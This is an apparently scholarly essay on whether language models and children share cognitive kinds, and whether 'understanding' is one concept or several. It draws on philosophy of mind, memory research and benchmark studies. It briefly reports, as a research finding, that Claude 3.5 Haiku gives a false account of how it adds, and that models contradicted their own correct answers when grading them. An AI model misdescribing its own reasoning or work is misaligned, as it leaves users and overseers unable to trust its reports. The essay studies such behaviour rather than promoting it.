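Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realization is much less common than philosophers supposed, and that artificial intelligence provides no good evidence for it. They wrote before large language models existed. McGrath and Russin consider deep neural networks the most plausible artificial examples so far, but accept that showing conclusively that a particular network realizes a human capacity would require more technical and philosophical work.

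### Clusters with a common cause

On the philosopher Richard Boyd's account, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because something keeps them together. This gives a way to justify a classification instead of assuming it. Biological species are the usual example. Michaelian, in *Is memory a natural kind?*, considers how zoologists would decide whether dingoes and pet dogs belong to one kind. They would list the features of body and behaviour that the animals share, then look for common genes and environmental conditions that explain why these features occur together. No single feature has to be essential, so a dog that cannot bark is still a dog.

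A child who has learned column addition can usually also add longer numbers, write out the working and find mistakes in someone else's. These abilities go together because the child uses the same procedure for all of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably learned to do sums and to explain them through different processes, so some of these abilities seem to have separate causes in the model. On Boyd's account, this is a reason to classify the model's skill as a different kind from the child's, even when their answers are the same. A reasoning model that writes out the columns before it answers is more like the child, because the same written procedure can produce both the total and the explanation.

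Boyd's account also suggests that researchers should split a cluster into two kinds if it turns out to have two separate causes, and combine two clusters into one kind if they turn out to have the same cause. Memory is the standard precedent for splitting.

### How researchers split memory

In the 1950s, surgeons treated a patient known as H.M. for life-threatening epilepsy by removing the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides. H.M. could still read, write, learn new skills and remember much of childhood, but could no longer retain new facts or events. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the argument that researchers based on such cases:

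1. Declarative memory, which is for facts and events, and procedural memory, which is for skills, can each fail without the other.
2. If two capacities can each fail without the other, they have separate mechanisms.
3. Each instance of a single kind has only one mechanism.
4. Declarative and procedural memory are therefore different kinds.

Craver accepts this conclusion about memory but thinks the rule of one mechanism per kind is too strong. Either kidney can fail without the other, but both do the same kind of filtering. The same rule would threaten the idea of a self. A disc looks larger among small circles than among large ones, but people who reach for it open their fingers to the right width either way. Conscious sight and reaching therefore seem to have separate mechanisms. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran concluded from this and similar evidence that the unified self is an illusion.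 Craver replies that a self might be a bundle of such capacities, just as a mouse has many mechanisms and is still one kind of animal.

Craver holds that separate mechanisms justify splitting a cognitive kind only if the capacities also differ in what triggers them and what they are for, or in how they arose. Declarative and procedural memory differ in these ways. People form declarative memories when they come across facts or live through events, and use them in conversation. They form procedural memories by practising. Procedural memory also evolved earlier, and even sea slugs have it.

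The same question arises within the model's addition. Experimenters can disturb its last-digit pathway and leave much of its estimate of size intact, so the simple rule would split its addition into two kinds. But both pathways respond to the same numbers and contribute to the same answer, and neither can find the total alone. Craver imagines a similar pair of mechanisms, each necessary but not sufficient for a capacity, and sees little reason to split that capacity. The comparison is imperfect because Craver's mechanisms do nothing intelligible alone, while a rough estimate and a last digit each make sense without the other. Still, if the aim is to explain how the model gets its sums right, splitting its addition in two adds little.

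The precedent is less secure than textbooks suggest. De Brigard (2019) calls the division the "standard model of memory" but says only that the findings behind it "purportedly" support it. In *Mental Kinds as Human Kinds*, Springle and Goldwasser (2026) argue that declarative memory is a human kind, meaning that people partly construct it, as they do categories of mental disorder such as schizophrenia.

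Michaelian turns Marr's levels into a stricter test, under which two memory systems belong to the same kind only if they share a task, a procedure and a physical implementation of that procedure, each described as generally as necessary. Episodic memory and memory for general knowledge pass, so both belong to a single kind, declarative memory. Human memory and computer memory fail, starting with the task, because only human memory has to solve the problem of what to forget.

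On this test, the child's ability differs in kind from the model's, but also from the cash register's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against making hardware part of the definition of a capacity, because computers would then lack every human capacity by definition, whatever experiments showed. They recommend comparing algorithms instead.

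### The verdicts on addition

| Test | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies | Does either system only repeat answers that someone else worked out? | No, so either may really add |
| Task | Do they compute the same thing? | Yes for short numbers, uncertain for long ones |
| Algorithm | Do they take the same steps? | No |
| Multiple realization | Do the differences help to produce a shared ability, and do they exceed ordinary variation? | Same kind, perhaps with two realizations |
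| Property cluster | Does one cause hold the same abilities together in both? | Probably not, so different kinds |
| Splitting | Do the model's pathways differ in their triggers and purpose? | No, so its addition is one kind |
| All three levels | Do they share a task, an algorithm and hardware? | No, so different kinds |

Tests of what the ability achieves tend to put the child and the model in the same kind, while tests of how each achieves it tend to separate them. If a difference in kind means succeeding and failing for different reasons, the algorithm matters most, because it largely determines which sums go wrong. By that standard, column addition and the model's method differ in kind, although both are ways of adding. This does not show that the child and the model differ in kind as a whole, since each can use more than one method.

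### Categories made for machines

Millière and Rathkopf think that competence depends on how general a method is. A network with a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no person had ever added that way, but a network that relied on a table of memorized sums would not. Claude 3.5 Haiku falls somewhere between these cases, since its method may not extend to much longer numbers. Concluding that it does not really add just because it adds differently from us would be what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot amount to real competence, however well it works.

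Millière and Rathkopf expect research on models to start from human capacities and then move away from them. As researchers learn more about a model's mechanisms, they may have to redescribe the capacity they were looking for, and the new description will change which mechanisms they look for next. This could eventually produce "a novel ontology of cognitive kinds", a set of categories that explains the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than human categories do. Millière and Rathkopf use the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for the categories that guide such a search. Researchers may start by looking for human memory or human addition, but a system does not have to match the human version to count as having a cognitive capacity.

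Psychologists began with a single category of memory and ended up with several new ones. Research on addition in language models might similarly lead to a category for combining a rough estimate with an exact detail. That category would be useful if models also handled dates and measurements this way and made the same sort of mistake with each. For now, a new set of kinds is only a possibility.

Finding such categories requires looking inside the models. Some philosophers have argued that psychologists can ignore both brains and neural networks because of multiple realization, the idea that the same mind could run on different hardware. McGrath and Russin reply with another point about chess. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing new from the shape of the pieces, but someone working out the rules by watching can see that the pieces in the front row all look alike and infer that they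 probably move alike. Cognitive scientists do not know the rules of the mind in advance, so they need such clues.

Linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, doubt that such clues reveal much about people. They say language models reveal as much about human language as aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. Children encounter at most about ten million tokens of language a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which would take a child 30,000 years. This is a good reason not to assume that a circuit in a model also exists in the brain. But aeroplanes do fly, so the comparison does not rule out that people and models share a capacity.

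### Do kinds depend on our purposes?

An engineer may put birds and aeroplanes in one category while a zoologist separates them, and cognitive kinds may be just as flexible. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that Boyd's account cannot avoid convention, because researchers have to decide which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

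Whether the child's addition and the model's are the same cognitive kind depends partly on whether the kind is defined by the steps that produce a total or by the training that put those steps in place. It also depends on how detailed the description is. Both combine partial results, but the child combines units and tens, while the model combines the total's size and last digit.

Researchers have already disagreed about what counts as part of the mechanism for another ability, drawing analogies. Language models do well at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that they have no general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do unreliably unless they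 can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf use the case to show that a failure may come from outside the ability under test. The models may have the whole ability and still fail these puzzles, unless counting is part of drawing the analogies, in which case they lack part of the ability.

The claim that a model has a different kind of ability can be factual even if the answer depends on our interests, because some classifications serve a given purpose better than others. A shopkeeper who only needs correct totals can treat a child, a cash register and a language model alike, as long as all are reliable on the sums that come up. A teacher who wants to know which sums a pupil will get wrong can't treat them alike, because a pupil who forgets to carry and a model that misjudges the size of the answer will get different sums wrong. If the teacher used the model's errors to predict the pupil's,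 many predictions would fail, whatever the teacher preferred. Michaelian similarly argues that anyone who tries to predict the distortions of human memory from those of a computer will usually fail.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, proposes to take mechanisms out of the definition of a kind. On this view, a kind depends on a stable cluster of properties, and a shared mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for that stability. To classify a model's addition, researchers would check whether the abilities that accompany addition in people, such as coping with longer numbers and spotting mistakes, also reliably accompany it in the model. They could measure this without first agreeing on where one mechanism ends and another begins.

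## The case for a single concept of understanding

By several tests, a child's addition and a language model's belong to different cognitive kinds. A teacher can still ask whether each understands addition, and defenders of a single concept hold that "understand" means the same thing in both questions. On their view, the same standard applies to every system, however strange its inner workings, and a system either meets it or falls short.

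The word "poison" covers substances that work by different mechanisms. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while curare, which hunters put on arrow tips, blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The mechanisms have little in common, yet both substances are poisons in the same sense. A chemist who finds another mechanism has found a new kind of poison and doesn't need a new meaning for the word. Some poisons are also stronger than others, so a single concept can still allow for degrees.

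### "Alien intelligence" as a way to avoid the question

If a chatbot explains a court ruling well and then contradicts itself about a nearly identical case, an admirer might say that it understands the law in its own way. The admirer can then attribute a right answer on the next case to the chatbot's understanding and a wrong answer to how different that understanding is. Because no result counts against the claim, it doesn't help anyone predict what the chatbot will do.

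Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner make a related complaint about the phrase "alien intelligence" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. People who use it usually mean that the models' behaviour is obviously intelligent but the processes behind it are little like ours. Millière and Buckner call this an "almost complete dodge" because it treats behaviour as enough to show intelligence, even though a student who has memorized the answer key gives the same answers as one who has worked them out. The second judgement also weakens the first, because a high score on a human test is weaker evidence of intelligence in a system that works differently.

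The phrase "alien intelligence" was more useful in biology and physics, where writers applied it to machine learning before the current language models appeared. Some hoped that machines would free science from human bias. AlphaFold, for instance, may succeed with proteins because it uses features too complex for people to follow. Whether or not the label fits, scientists broadly agree on the goal of predicting nature, but Millière and Buckner see no such clear standard for judging a conversation.

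This objection applies to claims of difference that nobody has spelled out, but some claims are precise enough to test. For example, the claim that models treat the need for the car at the car wash as one cue among several would be false for a model that said "drive" no matter how far away the car wash was.

### What people use the concept for

A second argument starts from why people say that someone knows or understands something. The philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that the concept of knowledge helps people pick out good informants. The concept of understanding seems to have a similar use. When a boiler breaks down, its owner wants someone who can explain why it failed and who can also handle an unfamiliar boiler. People who say that a plumber understands boilers are recommending the plumber for both tasks.

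An owner who asks a chatbot about the boiler needs the same two things. On this argument, the standard should be the same whether the candidate learned from an apprenticeship or from a trillion words of text. A chatbot that meets the standard in an unusual way still understands boilers, and one that fails it has no other kind of understanding that makes up for the failure.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a similar point about knowledge. They imagine Adam, who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and accepts that it answered "Madrid", but denies that it knows the answer. If Adam is right, the correct answer looks like a fluke, and it's unclear why he should ask Claude about geography again. Crediting Claude with knowledge explains the answer and suggests what else to ask it.

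Adam could reply that a good record is enough. People rely on thermometers without thinking that thermometers know the temperature. But a record covers only the sorts of cases already tried, and the boiler's owner wants help with new ones. We have a good idea of how far to extend a person's record, since someone who can repair five makes of boiler can probably repair a sixth. We know less about how far to extend a model's. For example, the small model that solved scrambled sliding puzzles could not solve a board one move from completion.

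The same standard of understanding may call for different tests for humans and AI systems. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated or memorized questions from earlier tests. The same reasoning applies to a model whose success doesn't carry over to new versions of a task. But a model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception rather than of thought.

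A pluralist can object that people use the concept of understanding for more than deciding whom to rely on. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when an AI system is a tool, while internal structure matters more to researchers who study a chess program to learn its strategies. With a therapist or a companion, people may also care about subjective experience. A mourner may want to talk to a person who knows what grief is like, even if a machine would give better advice. A defender of the single concept can answer that the mourner wants sympathy as well as understanding, but that answer is harder to maintain if knowing what grief is like is part of understanding it.

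### What both kinds would have in common

A third argument is that anyone who speaks of two kinds of understanding has to say what makes both of them understanding. Cyanide and curare are two kinds of poison because both can do serious harm in small amounts. A wooden decoy is not a different kind of duck, even though it fools ducks. Someone who says that models have a different kind of understanding therefore needs a reason to think that models understand at all, and don't just resemble things that do. Any good reason will name something that people and models share, and that shared feature looks like a single concept of understanding.

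Ordinary speech offers some support for a single concept. "The suitcase and the curtains were both light" sounds like a joke if the suitcase weighs little and the curtains are pale, because "light" has two meanings. Cappelen and Dever point out that it doesn't sound like a joke to say that both Simon and ChatGPT answered our question. They also argue that such talk is literal. People who say that their refrigerator is angry will take it back when questioned, but people who say that ChatGPT found the error in their code will insist that it did.

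This shows that people apply the word "understand" to humans and AI systems in the same sense, but not that they apply it correctly. People would also insist that a spelling checker found an error, though few of them think it understands English.

The argument also leaves open how much the shared core contains. It might be no more than the commonsense idea that understanding something means seeing how it fits together. The less the core contains, the more widely systems can differ in how they meet it.

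### One concept, opposite verdicts

People who agree that there is one concept can disagree completely about whether language models satisfy it. Cappelen and Dever give the most sweeping positive answer. Their argument has three steps:

1. **Observation.** ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions, corrects its mistakes and gives arguments.
2. **Connections.** Mental capacities come in networks. Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Choosing actions and answers to suit one's goals takes reasoning.
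3. **Conclusion.** Language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

Sensible conversation is meant as evidence of understanding, not a definition of it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be found in the same position. Similarly, Block's machine that looks up its replies shows only that sensible conversation could mislead us. According to Cappelen and Dever, a sceptic has to name something that people have, show that understanding requires it, and show that models lack it.

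They also reject two shortcuts. The first is to say that a model is "just" autocomplete. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it is also a work of art, so a true description of what something is made of doesn't show that it is nothing more. The second is to infer from poor performance that a model has no mind at all. By the same reasoning, aliens with perfect memories might conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

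Sceptics have proposed several things that models lack. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Searle concludes that the person seems to understand Chinese but does not. Other sceptics, whom Chen and colleagues describe, hold that words refer to things only through the senses and movement, or through an intention to communicate. On the first view, a model trained only on text can produce sentences about strawberries without referring to strawberries. Some philosophers add that certain things can't be understood without experience. For example, a mother might tell her 13-year-old daughter, who knows the word "love", that she doesn't know what love is because she hasn't experienced it.

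These sceptics could accept every connection in Cappelen and Dever's second step. They could argue that understanding a question requires beliefs and goals, that a system without a body or a place in the world cannot have them, and that such a system therefore doesn't understand the question. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this argument and call the person who makes it a "humanist". They infer from ChatGPT's understanding of questions that it has beliefs and goals, while the humanist infers from its lack of beliefs and goals that it doesn't understand. Since both sides accept the same connections, the choice between their verdicts depends on whether we are more confident that ChatGPT understands questions or that it lacks what understanding requires.

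There is reason for caution in both directions, because people learned these connections from other people, in whom the capacities usually occur together. Whether they also occur together in models is part of the dispute. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds correctly but gives a false account of its method. Cappelen and Dever say only that the connections make it reasonable to infer one capacity from another unless there is strong evidence against it, and for some models and capacities there is such evidence.

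Grzankowski and colleagues take a position in between. They would let us speak of models' beliefs, desires and knowledge in the way we say that a cat wants to go out, without implying that its desires are just like ours. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness, which requires stronger assumptions about what the system is like.

Cappelen and Dever also accept that a mind "much like ours" need not be exactly like ours. Models are never hungry, and they may reason well where people reason badly. They might even have states that resemble belief but differ enough to be something else. This last possibility is a problem for a strict defender of the single concept. If a state can be close to belief without being belief, a system might also have something close to understanding that is useful in its own right. Saying only that the system fails the test would leave this out.

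### One genus with several species

One could reply to the case for a single concept by accepting the shared core and dividing it into kinds. A doctor who hears that a patient has swallowed poison knows that the patient is in danger, but has to know which poison it was to choose an antidote. Likewise, we could say that a system "understands" to mean that it grasps how things fit together, and use the kind of understanding it has to predict where it will make mistakes. On this view, understanding is a single concept that includes several kinds, and people and models may have different ones.

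This reply removes much of the conflict, since two systems could both meet a single standard and still succeed and fail for different reasons. The defender of the single concept rules out using that difference to credit a system that fails the standard with another kind of understanding.

The reply works only if the genus has some content, and a similar debate about intelligence shows how hard it can be to supply. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast two positions. Realists hold that intelligence is one capacity, which different systems have to different extents. Pluralists hold that there are many intelligences, each tied to a certain kind of agent and environment, with no common measure. As an example of realism, the paper gives a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter,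 which can be written as

*intelligence of π = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)*

Here *π* is the system, *μ* is an environment, *V(π, μ)* is how well the system achieves its goals there, and *w(μ)* is that environment's weight in the total. The formula combines the system's success across all environments into a single number. Which of two systems ranks higher may depend on the weights, as with the scores for planning errands and recalling case law.

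Realists and pluralists interpret the navigation of desert ants differently. An ant keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled, and uses the result to find its way home across ground without landmarks. The method would work badly in a forest, where there are obstacles and landmarks are a better guide. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist replies that "finding a path" is a human description of what the ant does, and that ants and people face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

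Oldenburg and colleagues argue that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligence, then nearly every living species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They add that, on this view, it would be a mistake to speak of "understanding" in artificial systems at all. A thorough pluralist therefore can't easily say that models understand in a different way, which supports the argument that two kinds of understanding need something in common.

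Realism doesn't require a single ranking, however. Oldenburg and colleagues note that different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory. They also describe mixed positions, such as believing in one underlying capacity but testing each domain separately because no universal test is practical yet. A mixed position suits understanding particularly well, because understanding is always of something. We can say in the same sense that a system understands English grammar and that it understands how objects fall, without combining the two into an overall score.

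### Understanding as a continuum

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to verdicts that a system either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely. One of their examples is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could answer correctly. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to take this into account. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind.

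Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what followed from the changes, such as that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Another possible explanation, then, is that the models could represent beliefs but did not know enough about bags. These were early models, so the example is weak evidence of what current ones can do, but it shows why one failure rarely proves that a whole capacity is missing.

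Keller and Eisenmann also reject the view that models are too different from people for any human term to apply. Those who hold this view often argue that a program trained to predict the next word cannot develop anything as complex as thought. Keller and Eisenmann compare this training to evolution, in which the simple requirements of surviving and reproducing have led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. They conclude that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum, that people themselves have these capacities to different degrees, and that it is too early to dismiss the idea that models understand.

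A single concept of understanding can allow for degrees, provided that we say how much is enough for a given purpose. A hospital should demand a better understanding of anxiety from a system that prescribes drugs than from one that answers general questions. But degrees don't show that people and models are on the same scale. One model might be good at working out what people believe and bad at knowing what they can see, while a young child might be the reverse. Keller and Eisenmann mention the suggestion that a model would show theory of mind in its own way, because it perceives the world differently. Their argument counts against saying that models understand nothing, and against treating any difference as a complete break, but it allows for differences in kind.

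### Changing the concept to fit new cases

A further reply is that people developed the concept of understanding to describe one another, and that it may need to change now that AI systems are candidates too. Something similar happened with weight. For everyday purposes on Earth, nobody needs to distinguish weight (how strongly gravity pulls on an object) from mass (how much matter it contains), because the two rise and fall together. But an astronaut on the Moon has the same mass as on Earth and weighs about a sixth as much, so physicists need both concepts.

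In people, giving correct answers, explaining them and coping with new cases tend to go together. If models have some of these abilities without the others, the single word "understanding" may no longer be enough. Cappelen and Dever are open to changing our concepts in this way. They call language models a new philosophical species and want philosophers to see how the models challenge our concepts. This is in slight tension with their own argument, which relies on applying the familiar concept to ChatGPT unchanged.

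Defenders of the single concept can point to a danger in revising it. If we lowered the standard until chatbots met it, the sentence "chatbots understand medicine" would become true even though the chatbots had not improved. Patients who took the word in its old sense would trust them too much. Chen and colleagues raise a similar worry about the American bar exam. GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of candidates, but a law student's high score also suggests relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases, and the model's score might not. A revision would avoid the danger if it gave each of these abilities its own name, but not if it kept the old word for only some of them.

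### Removing the word

The debate may look like a quarrel about a word. One way to check is to separate the word's meanings and see whether any disagreement remains. The philosopher William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. On whether the man goes round the squirrel, James answered that he does if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind it, then to the other side. Once people have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

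David Chalmers developed a general test for such cases in a 2011 paper on verbal disputes. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find it, the dispute was not only about the word, but if they find nothing despite having plenty of other vocabulary, it probably was. They also have to avoid close synonyms such as "grasp" and "comprehend", because otherwise they could continue the same dispute using those words.

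The test can be applied to an example from Chen and colleagues, in which four scientists disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety in its activations, another has its excellent test scores, a third has studied its training and its contact with the world, and the fourth has an account of what, if anything, it experiences. Suppose they accept all of each other's findings. If they also make the same predictions about how the system will treat new patients, and agree on how far to trust it, their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "understands". If one of them expects it to misjudge patients who describe their anxiety in unusual terms, they disagree about something they can check.

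In the wider debate, several disagreements remain after the ban:

| Topic | What people still disagree about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Will a model that solves a problem also solve versions that people see as the same? | Changing one detail at a time and comparing the errors with people's |
| Explanation | Can a model say why its answer is right, and what would follow if the facts were different? | Asking for consequences before the model can try them out |
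| Reliance | When should someone act on a model's answer without checking it? | Records of errors in similar cases, and a judgement about how much harm an error would do |
| Experience | Does a model feel anything? | No agreed test exists |

Part of the dispute between degree and kind can be stated without the word "understanding". People who see a difference in degree expect models' strange errors to disappear along with their ordinary ones as the models improve, while people who see a difference in kind expect some strange errors to remain, or new ones to appear, even when the models' average scores pass those of humans.

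The choice between one concept of understanding and several depends partly on facts. If generalization, explanation and reliability usually occur together, a single word is convenient, because evidence of one is then evidence of the others. If they often occur separately, a single word will mislead people. The choice is also partly verbal, since two people could agree about everything in the table and still disagree about whether to call the result one kind of thing or several.

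These abilities do seem to separate in current models. In the tests with invented physical laws, GPT-5.5 made better predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed the test in fewer worlds. The abilities can separate in people too, as the radiologist's intuitive diagnoses show. Nobody has yet measured whether they separate more often in models than in people, and the case for keeping a single word depends on the answer.

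## Predicting systems that fail in unfamiliar ways

Anyone who relies on a model has to guess how it will do on untried tasks, and the views in this debate lead to different guesses. If a model has less of the understanding that people have, it should fail mainly where people find things hard. A tester could give it harder and harder questions until it failed, and trust it with everything easier. If the model succeeds and fails for different reasons than people do, it may also fail where people find things easy, so doing well on hard questions is weak evidence that it will do well on easy ones.

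Results on the car wash and tire shop questions offer some support for both forecasts. Models that matched people overall still failed on easy cases, but models with better general reasoning had fewer such failures.

Human difficulty is also an imperfect standard for judging how a machine understands. People struggle to multiply long numbers in their heads because they can keep only a few digits in mind at once. A machine with more memory could do this easily and still understand multiplication as people do. A mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for a machine is better evidence of a difference in kind when an advantage like memory doesn't explain it.

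### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect the mismatch to last. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours, either outwardly, by acting as people would, or inwardly, by also using the same mechanisms. They call AI *strange* intelligence. It may do far better than people in one area and far worse in another, and even within one area it may combine great insight with errors few people would make.

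Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across environments. But they reject any single scale of intelligence, because nobody has a neutral way to weight the goals and environments. A scale based on human tasks would also hide our own limits. For example, we cannot detect electric fields in water or achieve most of our goals in the deep sea.

They argue that one bizarre failure does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and a creature immune to them might find our mistakes ridiculous. A high IQ score does not prove broad ability either. Skill at IQ puzzles may go together with other abilities in people, but the same may not be true of AI systems.

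This advice is better for avoiding bad inferences than for making good ones. Vision scientists know in advance which drawings will fool nearly everyone, but nobody has a comparable list of tasks that language models will get wrong. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of the time for a web app for practising chess endgames that can be won in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often the positions on it were impossible. A novice programmer might have struggled to build the board, but would at least have checked that the app served its purpose. Mineault and colleagues think newer models may not make this mistake, but say the next mistake will be just as hard to foresee.

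### One factor behind many scores

The case against a single scale also depends on how independently abilities vary. If a system's abilities all rose and fell together, one number would describe it well. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto calculated the single number per model that best accounted for differences in language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and found that it explained nearly 80% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

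These results suggest that models differ from each other mostly in degree, but they do not show how models differ from people. A hypothetical example illustrates this limit.

| Task (percentage correct) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60 | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| Writing software | 70 | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Planning an errand | 40 | 50 | 60 | 95 |

A single number can describe every difference among the three models, because each step from A to B to C adds 15 points in mathematics and 10 points in each of the other tasks. The person doesn't fit on this scale, because their mathematics score would put them more than four steps below Model B and their errands score would put them four and a half steps above it.

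Models could agree for reasons that have little to do with the nature of understanding. Most have similar designs and learn from much the same text, and their developers compete on the same benchmarks. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, which raises many scores at once. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give both the same questions and check whether the same ones are hard for both.

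Even among models, the one with the higher overall score can do worse in a particular area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Gaps this small can change as results come in, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166.

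### Potemkin understanding

Exams let teachers judge a student's understanding from a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the same exam may not work for a model. Their argument has four parts:

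1. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as right or wrong. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct.
2. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, *Fₕ*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that nobody in this set can answer correctly without holding *f\**.
3. Models have their own set of interpretations, *Fₗ*. If it is the same as *Fₕ*, a keystone works for models too.
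4. If it is different, a model may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. It then has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend.

A model could misunderstand haiku in a way no person would, and an exam might still catch it. The exam fails only if some wrong interpretation leads to the right answer on every keystone question. But teachers choose their questions to catch human errors, so they have no reason to expect the questions to catch other errors too.

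Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined the concept (the keystone question), and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples and edit existing ones. The table covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

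| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that the word did not rhyme.

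A model could make such errors because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, as people often do, or because it has no consistent idea of it. To find out, the researchers asked each model for an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the example was a good one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of the editing tasks wrong, so its mistakes may be closer to the consistent kind that people often make.

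In a second experiment, models wrote new questions related to benchmark questions they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. The models' grades contradicted their own answers about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. However, a model that makes a mistake in tracing a family tree may still understand what a cousin is.

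The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. The researchers give examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. Many students can recite a definition that they cannot apply, so a definition alone may be a poor test of understanding for people too. When models also had to judge several examples correctly, their later performance improved only modestly, which partly answers this objection. The models are also old now, so the results show that this kind of failure can be common, but not that it still is.

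### How people extrapolate

Like examiners, people who use models infer from one answer how well the model will answer related questions, usually without noticing. In 2024 Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. Participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then judged whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They were good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting models.

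People's guesses about models still followed a consistent pattern. The researchers used this pattern to simulate which questions people would give to a model. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led people to trust it on questions where it failed. A more capable model can therefore be riskier to rely on if its failures are harder to predict.

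Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones raises a similar problem. If a system has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

*pⁿ*

A system that gets 99% of steps right would finish 61% of 50-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Mineault and colleagues tested for this pattern by dividing the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. This ratio would be about 0.3 if the risk of failure were the same at every step. It was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people.

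A low ratio means that failures come early and that a system that survives the first stretch will probably finish. Suppose that success falls with task length along a Weibull curve, a standard formula for survival. If each group were given a task ten times as long as one it completes half the time, people would succeed about 21% of the time, models about 3%, and systems with constant risk 0.1%.

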